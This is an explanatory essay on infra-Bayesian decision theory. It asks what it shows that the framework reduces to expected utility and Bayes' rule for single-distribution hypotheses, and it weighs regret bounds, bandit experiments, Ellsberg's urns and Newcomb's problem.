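Unreported failures have a different effect. If every theorist tried one version and published only if it passed, a pass in the bottom row of the first table would still justify a probability of 0.83. But a reader might have arrived at the starting probability of 0.2 by judging published frameworks, all of which had already passed. That reader would count the pass twice by raising the probability when the next published framework also passed. The literature would also contain no failures from which to estimate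 how often bad frameworks fail.

### Estimating how often bad frameworks pass

Defenders of a particular framework can reply that theirs is tightly constrained. If its axioms were chosen independently of the classical theory and left no freedom to adjust the framework, then P(R|not G), the probability of the recovery if the framework is wrong, is low and the recovery is strong evidence. This reasoning is correct, so the dispute is about the size of P(R|not G), which nobody has measured.

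The rate at which bad frameworks pass is hard to estimate, partly because "not G" covers every bad framework, including those that no one has thought of. Mayo raises this objection to Bayesian accounts of scientific theories, asking what probability the evidence could have when the hypothesis is only "something else". Classifying frameworks by how they were built makes the estimate more manageable. Suppose 80% of bad frameworks are extensions of the classical theory that pass automatically, and the other 20% come from independent axioms and pass with probability 0.05. The overall rate is then 0.81. A reader who knows which kind a framework is should use the rate for that kind, so a recovery can count for more when the framework is tightly constrained than when it is an extension that passes automatically.

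The best way to tell which kind of recovery a framework has achieved is to read the proof. If the proof uses only the fact that some term vanishes at a chosen setting, every framework with such a term will recover the classical theory, whatever else it contains. A proof that depends on the framework's disputed axioms should fail when those axioms are replaced.

A reader can test this by writing down variants that are clearly bad by the chosen standard and counting how many still recover the classical theory. A few that pass are enough to refute a claim that recovery is rare. Showing that recovery is rare takes more variants. If bad variants pass 20% of the time, all ten in a sample will still fail about one time in nine. To rule out a pass rate above 5% with 95% confidence, 59 independently drawn variants would all have to fail. The choice of variants is also open to argument, because a defender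 can call the ones that pass irrelevant and a critic can add more of them.

Forecasts offer another estimate. Before attempting a proof, a theorist could write down the definitions and ask colleagues who know the classical theory how likely the recovery is. If they all say 99%, a success can teach them little. If they say 30% and the proof succeeds without any change to the definitions, they have learned something, but it supports the framework only if the recovery was more likely to succeed for a good framework than for a bad one.

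Setting P(R|G) to 0.99 is also open to question, because it assumes that the classical theory gives correct advice in its special case, so that a good framework would almost have to agree with it there. Someone who doubts expected utility might lower the value to 0.5. With P(R|not G) at 0.05, a successful recovery would then raise the probability of G from 0.2 to 0.71 instead of 0.83, and a failure would lower it to 0.12 instead of 0.003. A critic who thinks expected utility is wrong even when the agent knows every probability could put P(R|G) below P(R|not G), and would then count an exact recovery as evidence against the framework.

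## What does infra-Bayesianism's reduction to Bayesian decision theory show?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses all fail to describe the world exactly, a situation learning theorists call non-realizability. Kosoy told Filan in a podcast interview that it arises because the real world is much too complex for any model to capture. In one of her examples, the world produces an endless sequence of bits, and an agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is zero but has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. Any single probability distribution would also make predictions about the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use as its hypothesis the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be zero, whatever they predict about the odd bits.

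### Credal sets and the maxmin rule

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. The walker's credal set contains every probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.6, inclusive. Kosoy took the idea from imprecise probability, an older field with applications in economics, and told Filan that the main novelty was connecting it to reinforcement learning.

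The agent chooses by the *maxmin rule*. It rates each act f by its lowest expected utility over the credal set C,

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over the distributions p in C,

and picks the act with the highest rating. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, credits the axioms behind this rule to work that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989.

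If C contains a single distribution μ, there is only one expected utility to minimize over, so V(f) = E_μ[u(f)]. The agent then ranks acts exactly as a classical agent with the belief μ would, which proves the reduction for choice.

### Why credal sets are not enough

An agent that updates a credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, can lose its reason to follow a plan it has already made. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Kosoy, gives an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them.

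- COPY pays 1 if the agent's word matches the coin and 0 if it does not.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says. After heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

The agent plans to say "tails" after tails, because this helps in COPY and doesn't lower its reward in REVERSE HEADS. Its expected reward then depends on what it plans to say after heads.

| Plan for heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
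|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Under the maxmin rule, the agent's best plan is to say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately. Saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent and may depart from its plan. To be dynamically consistent, meaning that its later choices match its best earlier plan, the agent has to remember how much the tails branch contributed to its expected reward, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

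Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution. An *affine measure* is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an added constant, with neither number below zero. For a reward function f with values between 0 and 1, it gives the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

The scale factor λ records the prior probability of the agent's current branch, and the constant b records the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. After heads, both environments have λ = 0.5, with b = 0.5 for COPY and b = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

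An *infradistribution* Ψ is a set of such measures that meets further conditions. The agent rates f by its lowest value over the set, written E_Ψ[f]. One condition, normalization, requires a constant reward of 0 to have the value 0 and a constant reward of 1 to have the value 1.

### The exact condition for the reduction

Strictly, every infradistribution has more than one member. The definition requires that if a set contains a member, it also contains everything we can get from that member by a change that never lowers the value of any reward function, such as increasing b. Including these extra members leaves every minimum unchanged and puts sets that behave identically into the same standard form. A *minimal point* is a member that we cannot get from another member in this way. The framework reduces to the classical theory when the infradistribution has a single minimal point, which is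 how Aryal and colleagues state the condition.

If (λμ, b) is the only minimal point, every other member of Ψ gives each f at least as high a value, so E_Ψ[f] = λ × E_μ[f] + b. Normalization requires E_Ψ[0] = 0 and E_Ψ[1] = 1, so b = 0 and λ = 1. Therefore E_Ψ[f] = E_μ[f], the ordinary expected value.

A Bayesian agent with many hypotheses can also meet this condition. Infra-Bayesianism allows an agent to average infradistributions using prior weights. The result contains every weighted average that can be formed by taking one member from each infradistribution. If each infradistribution has one minimal point, so does the average. For example, equal weights on a rain probability of 0.25 and one of 0.6 produce a single distribution with a rain probability of 0.425. If the walker has no weights and puts both distributions into one set, there are two minimal points, and the walker rates each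 act by whichever is worse for that act.

### How the update rule becomes Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent observes an event L. Write μL for the part of μ that lies on L, and g for the reward the agent would have received in the cases that L excludes. Each affine measure first changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ × the expected value of g over the excluded cases).

The agent then renormalizes by subtracting the value of a constant reward of 0 from every b and dividing everything by the difference between the values of constant rewards of 1 and 0.

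With a single minimal point, the agent starts from (μ, 0). The first step gives (μL, c), where c is the expected reward from the excluded cases. A constant reward of 0 now has value c, and a constant reward of 1 has value μ(L) + c. Subtracting c and dividing by μ(L) gives (μL/μ(L), 0). The first entry is μ conditional on L, so the agent has applied Bayes' rule.

We can check this with the barometer example, dividing the walker's utilities by 10 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The high reading leaves a weight of 0.1 on rain and 0.3 on dry weather. After a low reading, which had probability 0.6, the walker would have taken the umbrella for a utility of 0.5, so b becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from b and dividing the weights by 0.4 gives 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather, the same as before.

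The value of b made no difference, because renormalization removes any finite constant when there is one minimal point. If the walker had planned to leave the umbrella at home after a low reading, b would have been 0.1, and that would have been removed too. In the coin example, however, COPY still has a constant of 0.5 after renormalization while REVERSE HEADS has 0, and this difference keeps the agent to its plan. Kosoy and Appel introduced the constant to make updating consistent, but it drops out in the one case where the framework recovers Bayes' rule, so recovering the rule cannot be evidence that they chose the constant well.

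Even if the infra-Bayesian update was derived from dynamic consistency and Bayes' rule came out as a result, recovering Bayes' rule adds no support beyond the consistency proof. With one distribution, dynamic consistency already requires Bayesian choices. If two plans differ only on L, their expected rewards differ by μ(L) times the difference between their conditional expectations, so any agent that sticks to its best plan must rank them as Bayes' rule does. An update that failed to recover Bayes' rule would therefore not have been dynamically consistent.

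### Other ways to rate an act

Maxmin is one of many rules for choosing with a credal set. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) describes several as ways to generalize expected utility, including one that rates each act by its highest expected utility. An agent could also rate each act by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities, or split the reward into two parts, find the lowest expected value of each separately, and add the two.

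When the set has only one member, all of these rules give the ordinary expected utility. The lowest and highest values are equal, so any weighted average of them has the same value. The split rule gives E_μ[r₁] + E_μ[r₂], which equals E_μ[r] because expectations add.

The rules disagree about the umbrella when the probability of rain can be anything from 0.25 to 0.6. For the split rule, let r₁ be the value of shelter from rain and r₂ the enjoyment of dry weather. Taking the umbrella provides 5 units of shelter if it rains and 5 of enjoyment if it is dry. Leaving it provides no shelter and 10 units of enjoyment if it is dry. For each choice and each kind of weather, r₁ and r₂ add up to the walker's original utility.

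| Rule | Take, rain 0.25 only | Leave, rain 0.25 only | Take, rain 0.25 to 0.6 | Leave, rain 0.25 to 0.6 | Choice on the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 | Take |
| Highest | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 | Leave |
| Average of lowest and highest | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.75 | Leave |
| Split | 5 | 7.5 | 3.25 | 4 | Leave |

Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, but the split rule gives it a value of 3.25. The rule uses a rain probability of 0.25 to value the shelter and 0.6 to value the enjoyment, and these cannot both be right. Agents that follow these rules also differ in what they can learn, but no difference appears on one-member sets.

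We can adapt the letter-count theory to this setting by scoring each act as its lowest expected utility, plus the number of letters in its name times the gap between its highest and lowest expected utilities. On the interval, "leave umbrella" scores 4 + 13 × 3.5 = 49.5. On a one-member set the gap is zero, so the rule reduces exactly to expected utility.

Some rules only exclude acts, without rating them. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) discusses one called maximality, which excludes an act if some other act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. On the interval, it permits both of the walker's acts, because each is better at one end. With one distribution, it permits only the acts with the highest expected utility, so it also reduces to the classical theory.

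The reduction does exclude some proposals. A walker who ignores probabilities and rates each act by its worst possible outcome gives leaving the umbrella a 0, even when certain that the probability of rain is 0.25. The walker therefore takes the umbrella when the classical theory recommends leaving it. Requiring agreement with the classical theory excludes this rule but leaves all the others to choose from.

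### Other ways to update

Economists have proposed several update rules for credal sets. Member-by-member conditioning, which they call full Bayesian updating, applies Bayes' rule to every distribution. Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, define for sets of priors, first discards every distribution except those that gave the observed event the highest probability. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, connects the two with a threshold ρ between 0 and 1. The agent keeps a distribution π after observing an event A if

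π(A) ≥ ρ × the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave to A,

and then applies Bayes' rule to the distributions it has kept. Setting ρ = 0 gives member-by-member conditioning, and ρ = 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating.

All of these rules reduce to Bayes' rule when the set has one member. That member gave the event the highest probability in the set, so it passes every threshold, and the agent conditions on the event as usual. Cheng connects the same two rules by instead shrinking the set toward its most likely members. A set with one member cannot shrink, so Cheng's family also reduces to Bayes' rule at every setting.

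Kovach illustrates the differences with an urn of red, blue and yellow balls. The credal set consists of all weighted averages of three distributions, which give red, blue and yellow the probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. After member-by-member conditioning, the probability of red ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first distribution, which gave "not yellow" the highest probability (0.9), so the probability of red becomes 0.5.

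We can also compare the infra-Bayesian update, which needs a value for the reward the agent would have received on yellow. The table shows the results for both 0 and 1. Each bet pays 1 if its color comes up and 0 if the other color does, and the agent rates each bet by its lowest value.

| Update rule | Value of a bet on red | Value of a bet on blue |
|---|---|---|
| Member by member | 0.25 | 0.25 |
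| Threshold ρ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow pays 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Infra-Bayesian, yellow pays 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The agent, choosing between a sure 0.4 and the bet on red, would take the sure amount under three of these rules and the bet under the other two. If it had started with only the second distribution, all five rules would give the Bayesian values, which are 0.75 for the bet on red and 0.25 for the bet on blue.

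Economists distinguish the rules by their axioms. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) gives axioms for member-by-member conditioning. The most important, as Cheng explains it, concerns an agent that would be indifferent between an act and a sure outcome x after learning that an event E is true. Before learning whether E is true, the agent should also be indifferent between x and an arrangement that yields the act if E is true and x if it is false. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom for maximum-likelihood updating covers a narrower class of preferences, comparing arrangements that yield the best possible outcome if E is false. An agent with one prior satisfies both axioms, so the one-prior case cannot help anyone choose between the rules.

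Pairing each of the four ratings in the umbrella table with each of the first three updates in the urn table gives twelve frameworks for credal sets, all of which recover both expected utility and Bayes' rule. Since each was certain to do so, the recovery has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them and gives no reason to prefer maxmin to its rivals.

### Two agents with matched random seeds

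Aryal and colleagues tested this reduction in code by comparing a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian agent on bandit problems, and the two agents produced identical curves. Each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the second arm was better in all four environments. The infra-Bayesian agent held its whole grid of candidate probabilities in a single affine measure, so taking the minimum over measures had no effect.

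The way this agent learns also makes the match unsurprising. For each arm, it stores the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. If the prior gives weight cᵢ to the hypothesis that the arm pays with probability pᵢ, the probability of a particular history is

Σ cᵢ × pᵢ^R × (1 − pᵢ)^(N − R), summed over the hypotheses.

Suppose an arm pays with probability 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. A reward on the first pull has probability 0.5, and rewards on both of the first two pulls have probability 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29. After one reward, the agent expects another with probability 0.29/0.5 = 0.58. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It raises the weight on the higher payout probability from 0.5 to 0.7, so the probability of another reward is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Aryal and colleagues describe the first calculation as "implicitly recreating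 Bayes' rule".

The experiment therefore compared two implementations of Bayes' rule. It is a useful check on the parts of the program that both agents need, such as counting rewards and turning expected values into choices. However, the curves could have matched even if the specifically infra-Bayesian parts were wrong.

| Possible error in the program | Would it make the curves differ? |
|---|---|
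| Crediting a reward to the wrong arm | Usually |
| Giving the hypotheses the wrong prior weights | Usually |
| Taking the highest value instead of the lowest | No |
| Adding the wrong finite amount to b | No |
| Discarding a second affine measure that sets the minimum | No |

A test with two affine measures and a hand-computed answer could catch the last three errors. The coin example is one such test. After heads and before renormalization, the program should assign 0.25 to "heads" and 0.5 to "tails". Taking the highest value would instead give 1 and 0.75, leaving out b would give 0 for both, and discarding REVERSE HEADS would give 1 and 0.5.

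Passing that test would show that the program computes what Kosoy and Appel defined. Whether their definitions lead to good choices depends on how they perform in decisions with at least two minimal points, which the same paper examines in separate experiments.

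## What does infra-Bayesianism say that Bayesian decision theory does not?

The arguments for preferring infra-Bayesianism to the classical theory concern hypotheses with more than one member. The main argument is about non-realizability, because classical convergence results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that keeps following the same policy will eventually make accurate predictions if its prior gives the true environment a probability above zero, but its predictions may never become accurate if that probability is zero.

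Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the problem using an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and considers all biases equally likely. After s heads in n flips, this agent gives the next head a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips strictly alternate, its estimate approaches one half. The agent misses the pattern, although one half is the best estimate its hypotheses allow.

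Suppose instead that the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the run each time. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads and 10 tails, so it gives heads a probability of 0.67 just as a run of 32 tails begins. It still favors heads for the first 11 of those flips. In the next run, which is all heads, it favors tails for the first 21 flips, and its estimate never settles.

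An infra-Bayesian agent can describe the part of the world it understands and leave the rest open. It still needs at least one true hypothesis, but each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and it is true if the environment always stays within that set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) claims to greatly weaken the realizability assumption, not to remove it. The set of all distributions would always be true, but an agent with only this hypothesis could guarantee itself nothing better than the worst outcome.

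### Can an agent avoid non-realizability?

One reason to expect non-realizability is that the world contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every strategy in the class may itself lie outside it. If Alice's strategy is outside the class, Bob's assumption about her is false. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learners is an open problem, known as the grain of truth problem.

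Gelb also argues that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. A reader of her post questioned how much this matters for learning. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But a learner can ask about a network of n points that are all connected, where the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The learner can then identify the function without being able to compute it in general.

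The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right about exact descriptions, but it leaves open how often a Bayesian agent with approximate hypotheses would do badly in practice, as the alternating coin shows.

Gelb's main example of a case where Bayesian decision theory does badly is a betting game with two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A predictor, Omega, chooses which question to ask Bob, a Bayesian. Bob may bet on an answer, winning 1.1 if he is correct and losing 1 if not, or he may refuse to bet. He assumes that his bet has no connection to the right answer, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 by betting. But Omega can predict both the right answers and Bob's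 answers, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. For any bets she might place, some distribution in her set gives her a negative expected result, so she refuses and gets 0. Bob would also refuse if he assigned a probability of about 0.1 or more to Omega playing against him in this way. Gelb argues that Bob would then have to accept an odd causal structure, in which his answer and the truth are connected. Ingrid has the advantage of not having to describe how Omega's choice comes to depend on the answers.

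### Measuring regret against an adversary

In a classical bandit problem, regret is the reward an agent loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses a weaker standard for environments that can change in every round. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know. The agent picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution in that arm's set, and the agent observes an outcome drawn from it. The regret over T rounds is

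T × V* − (the lowest expected total reward to which the adversary can hold the agent),

where V* is the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew the credal sets.

When the probability of rain can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.6, V* is 5, the value of taking the umbrella. A walker who takes it every day therefore has no regret by Kosoy's measure. But if the probability is 0.25 every day, this walker earns 2.5 less per day than one who leaves the umbrella at home, a loss that a classical measure of regret would count.

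Adding more precise hypotheses recovers some of what the weaker standard gives up. Suppose the walker also considers the hypothesis that the probability of rain is exactly 0.25, and this is correct. Both hypotheses are then true, and V* for the second is 7.5. A learner with low regret under every true hypothesis must average close to 7.5. Appel and Kosoy make the general point that such a learner earns at least about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees.

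Kosoy's learning algorithm judges each arm by its worst case under a given hypothesis, but chooses optimistically among hypotheses. It keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence has not excluded, finds the one whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward, and plays that arm. If the outcomes fit the hypothesis, the agent earns at least that reward. Otherwise, it can exclude hypotheses and choose again.

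### Do the bounds match the classical rates?

The bounds need assumptions about the credal sets. In Kosoy's thesis, a hypothesis consists of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. In one example, a program controls a city's traffic lights. The expected numbers of trips to the beach and to the cinema add up to an unknown constant, but the split between them can vary arbitrarily from day to day. The reward must also be convex and must not change too steeply with the outcome, and the hypotheses must fit into a finite-dimensional space.

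Requiring equations excludes the umbrella example, because when the only outcomes are rain and dry weather, an equation either fixes the probability of rain or leaves it open. It cannot express a range from 0.25 to 0.6. Kosoy shows that inequalities can make learning much harder. She constructs a family of problems that approaches hypotheses defined by single inequalities, where regret grows at least as fast as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)) in D dimensions. With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, so the average regret per round shrinks very slowly.

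In an ordinary linear bandit, each arm has D known features, and its expected reward is a linear function of them. This is a special case of her setting, and the best possible regret in it grows as D√T, ignoring logarithms. The table compares the new bounds with this rate, leaving out logarithms and some factors that depend on the number of equations and the geometry of the credal sets.

| Result | Setting | Bound on regret | Ordinary linear bandit |
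|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear equations constrain the expected outcome | D²√T | Too large by a factor of D |
| Appel and Kosoy | Similar equations, with finitely many arms and outcomes | D√T | Matches the known rate |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Arms and outcomes fill balls, and rewards are linear | √T times a polynomial in the dimensions | Matches in T |

Unlike the reduction to expected utility on one-member sets, this recovery could fail, and in 2024 it partly did. Kosoy acknowledged the extra factor of D and listed closing the gap as a problem for future work. Nobody had shown that her algorithm performs as well as a classical one, though a loose upper bound does not prove that it performs worse. The 2025 result removed the extra factor, so we now know that, at least in this class of problems, a learner can prepare for an adversary without a worse rate in D or T when there is no adversary.

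To get the improved bound, Appel and Kosoy had to solve a problem that does not arise with single distributions. Suppose a true hypothesis gives an arm an expected reward of at least 0.7, its actual average reward is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. That prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic. Their estimation method works like a betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions contradict it. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The method keeps total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever, and both contradictions of the true hypothesis and overestimates of the reward must stay small.

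Appel and Kosoy also prove a bound for problems with several steps per episode, where each action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. With H steps, S states, A actions and T episodes, their bound on regret grows as H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ordinary problems with single distributions are a special case, so the √T bound also applies to them, though the factor S³ may not be the best possible there.

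Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 work gives an algorithm known to run efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak give one that runs in polynomial time for a narrower class, and report that several small generalizations of that class are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for those probably do not exist. Their bound also requires the equations to avoid a near-tangent position, where a small error in an equation can cause a large error in which outcomes it allows. Their proof that no learner can improve on √T is that their class contains ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already known.

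These theorems show that agents can learn to satisfy the maxmin standard, but since V* is itself a maxmin value, they don't show that maxmin is the right standard.

### Ellsberg's urns

Kosoy uses a classic experiment to motivate credal sets. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. People say how much they would pay for each of four bets, one for each combination of urn and color. Each bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that color. People usually value the two colors equally within each urn but value bets on the second urn less.

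If the value of money is linear, no single prior for each urn can produce this pattern. When the probability of red is q, the bet on red is worth 100q and the bet on black is worth 100(1 − q), so the two bets add up to 100 for either urn. The pattern would require the two bets on the first urn to add up to more than the two on the second.

A credal set allows the pattern. Suppose the agent's credal set for the second urn contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. Under maxmin, the bet on red is worth $40 because the lowest probability of red is 0.4, and the bet on black is worth $40 because the lowest probability of black is also 0.4. For the first urn, the agent uses only the probability 0.5, so each bet is worth $50.

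The pattern also distinguishes between rules that give the same values in the one-member case. Rating each bet by its highest expected value makes the bets on the second urn worth $60, more than those on the first. Averaging the lowest and highest makes them worth $50, the same as those on the first. People's answers therefore favor the lowest-value rule over these two as a description of this experiment, though they don't show whether people ought to choose this way.

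Suppose someone offers the agent the bet on red from the second urn for $41, and separately offers the bet on black for $41. If the agent considers each offer alone, it refuses both, even though buying both would cost $82 and pay $100 whatever the color. An agent that compares complete plans accepts both, because together they guarantee a gain of $18. This is one reason infra-Bayesianism's emphasis on keeping to the best earlier plan matters.

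The maxmin rule that explains the urns is older than infra-Bayesianism, so that explanation is not a contribution of the new framework. Kosoy notes that the rule has the same mathematical structure as a two-player zero-sum game. Earlier work also covers planning against the worst model in a known set and learning the payoffs of repeated games. Kosoy's results add a way to learn which credal set each arm has, even with infinitely many arms, and a bound on the reward lost while learning it.

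### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy has suggested a different argument for maxmin, which starts from what agents can learn. She made it in a forum comment, without proving its claims.

A decision rule gives each policy a score under each hypothesis. The agent has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. A class of hypotheses is learnable under the rule if there is a policy π_γ for each γ such that, for every hypothesis Λ in the class,

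(best possible score under Λ) − (score of π_γ under Λ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The policy π_γ must work for every hypothesis, while an agent that already knows Λ gets the best possible score. A patient enough agent should lose almost nothing by not knowing Λ at the start.

According to Kosoy, maxmin and any fixed mixture of the lowest and highest expected reward pass this test for a natural class of environments, roughly those with finitely many states where the agent can get from any state to any other. Rules that never give a larger set a lower score also seem to pass, but she finds them uninteresting because the agent can in effect assume that nature will cooperate. The split rule, which adds the lowest expected values of two parts of the reward, is not learnable in general.

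The test therefore distinguishes between rules that all reduce to expected utility on sets with one member. Unlike the reduction, it also gives a reason to distrust the split rule.

Kosoy leaves open whether any other interesting continuous rules are learnable. If some are, they could lead to new generalizations of infra-Bayesianism. If none are, she thinks this would be a new justification for maxmin. But even then, the mixtures would remain as alternatives that can disagree with maxmin, as an equal mixture does about the umbrella. Choosing maxmin over them would require some other argument for caution.

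### Two experiments with bandits

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on problems where its credal sets matter. In the first problem, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process chooses these probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4 instead of 0.3.

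Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some preferred the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have picked the second arm. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that a Bayesian with an ordinary prior would do worse.

Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret, measured against the better arm in the true environment, still grows linearly. If the first arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 in every round and the second with probability 0.4, the agent keeps choosing the second and loses an average of 0.3 per round. By Kosoy's maxmin measure, the same agent would have no regret, because it gets everything it could have guaranteed. Aryal and colleagues defend its refusal to switch by arguing that a hostile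 process could be making the first arm look attractive.

Their second experiment, the trap bandit, allows some learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe, with only these payoffs, or risky, in which case the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. Each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and rates each arm by how it does in the worse of the two kinds of world. Both kinds of agent use the same ordinary prior about which arm pays more.

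| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 0.015 |

A greedy agent always picks the arm with the highest current estimate. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it. This hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was 595.2.

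The regret figures fit a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 rounds. Each pull of the trapped arm would then lose, on average, 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.4 = 9.6 compared with the other arm, so the median cautious agent pulled it once. In the safe worlds, the median infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times, losing 0.4 each time.

On the same figures, if a greedy Bayesian gives the risky world a probability of α, the higher-reward arm is worth 0.7 − 10α and the other is worth 0.3, so the Bayesian prefers the higher-reward arm only if α is below 0.04. A Bayesian who initially considered the two kinds of world equally likely would avoid the trap, and would also lose about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent in safe worlds. The experiment supports infra-Bayesianism over confident and badly mistaken priors, but a cautious prior gives much the same protection.

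### How pessimistic is the agent?

The losses in safe worlds lead to a common-sense objection. An agent that allowed every possible environment and planned for the worst would seem to have to act in crazy ways, such as preparing for a stroke in the next few seconds. Defenders answer that an infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over many hypotheses, including one that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis is true, so on this view it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

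This answer makes the framework more sensible, but it also brings back the need to choose a prior. Suppose the walker gives weight w to the hypothesis that the probability of rain is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.6, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that it is exactly 0.25. Leaving the umbrella rates 4w + 7.5(1 − w) = 7.5 − 3.5w, and taking it still rates 5, so the walker leaves the umbrella if w is below 0.71 and takes it if w is higher. The choice depends on a number that the walker had to supply, just as a Bayesian's does, and the walker also had to choose the ends of the range.

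### Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also claim that infra-Bayesianism has an advantage in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1. A second, opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, recommends taking both because the contents are already fixed. If the predictor is right with probability α, an agent that always takes only the opaque box receives 10α dollars on average, and an agent that always takes both receives 10(1 − α) + 1. Taking only the opaque box has the higher average when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, the averages are $9 and $2.

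Their infra-Bayesian agent found the best policy at every predictor accuracy they tried. But they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so each policy had only one expected reward and taking a minimum changed nothing. The agent succeeded because it rated whole policies and took into account that the prediction depends on the policy.

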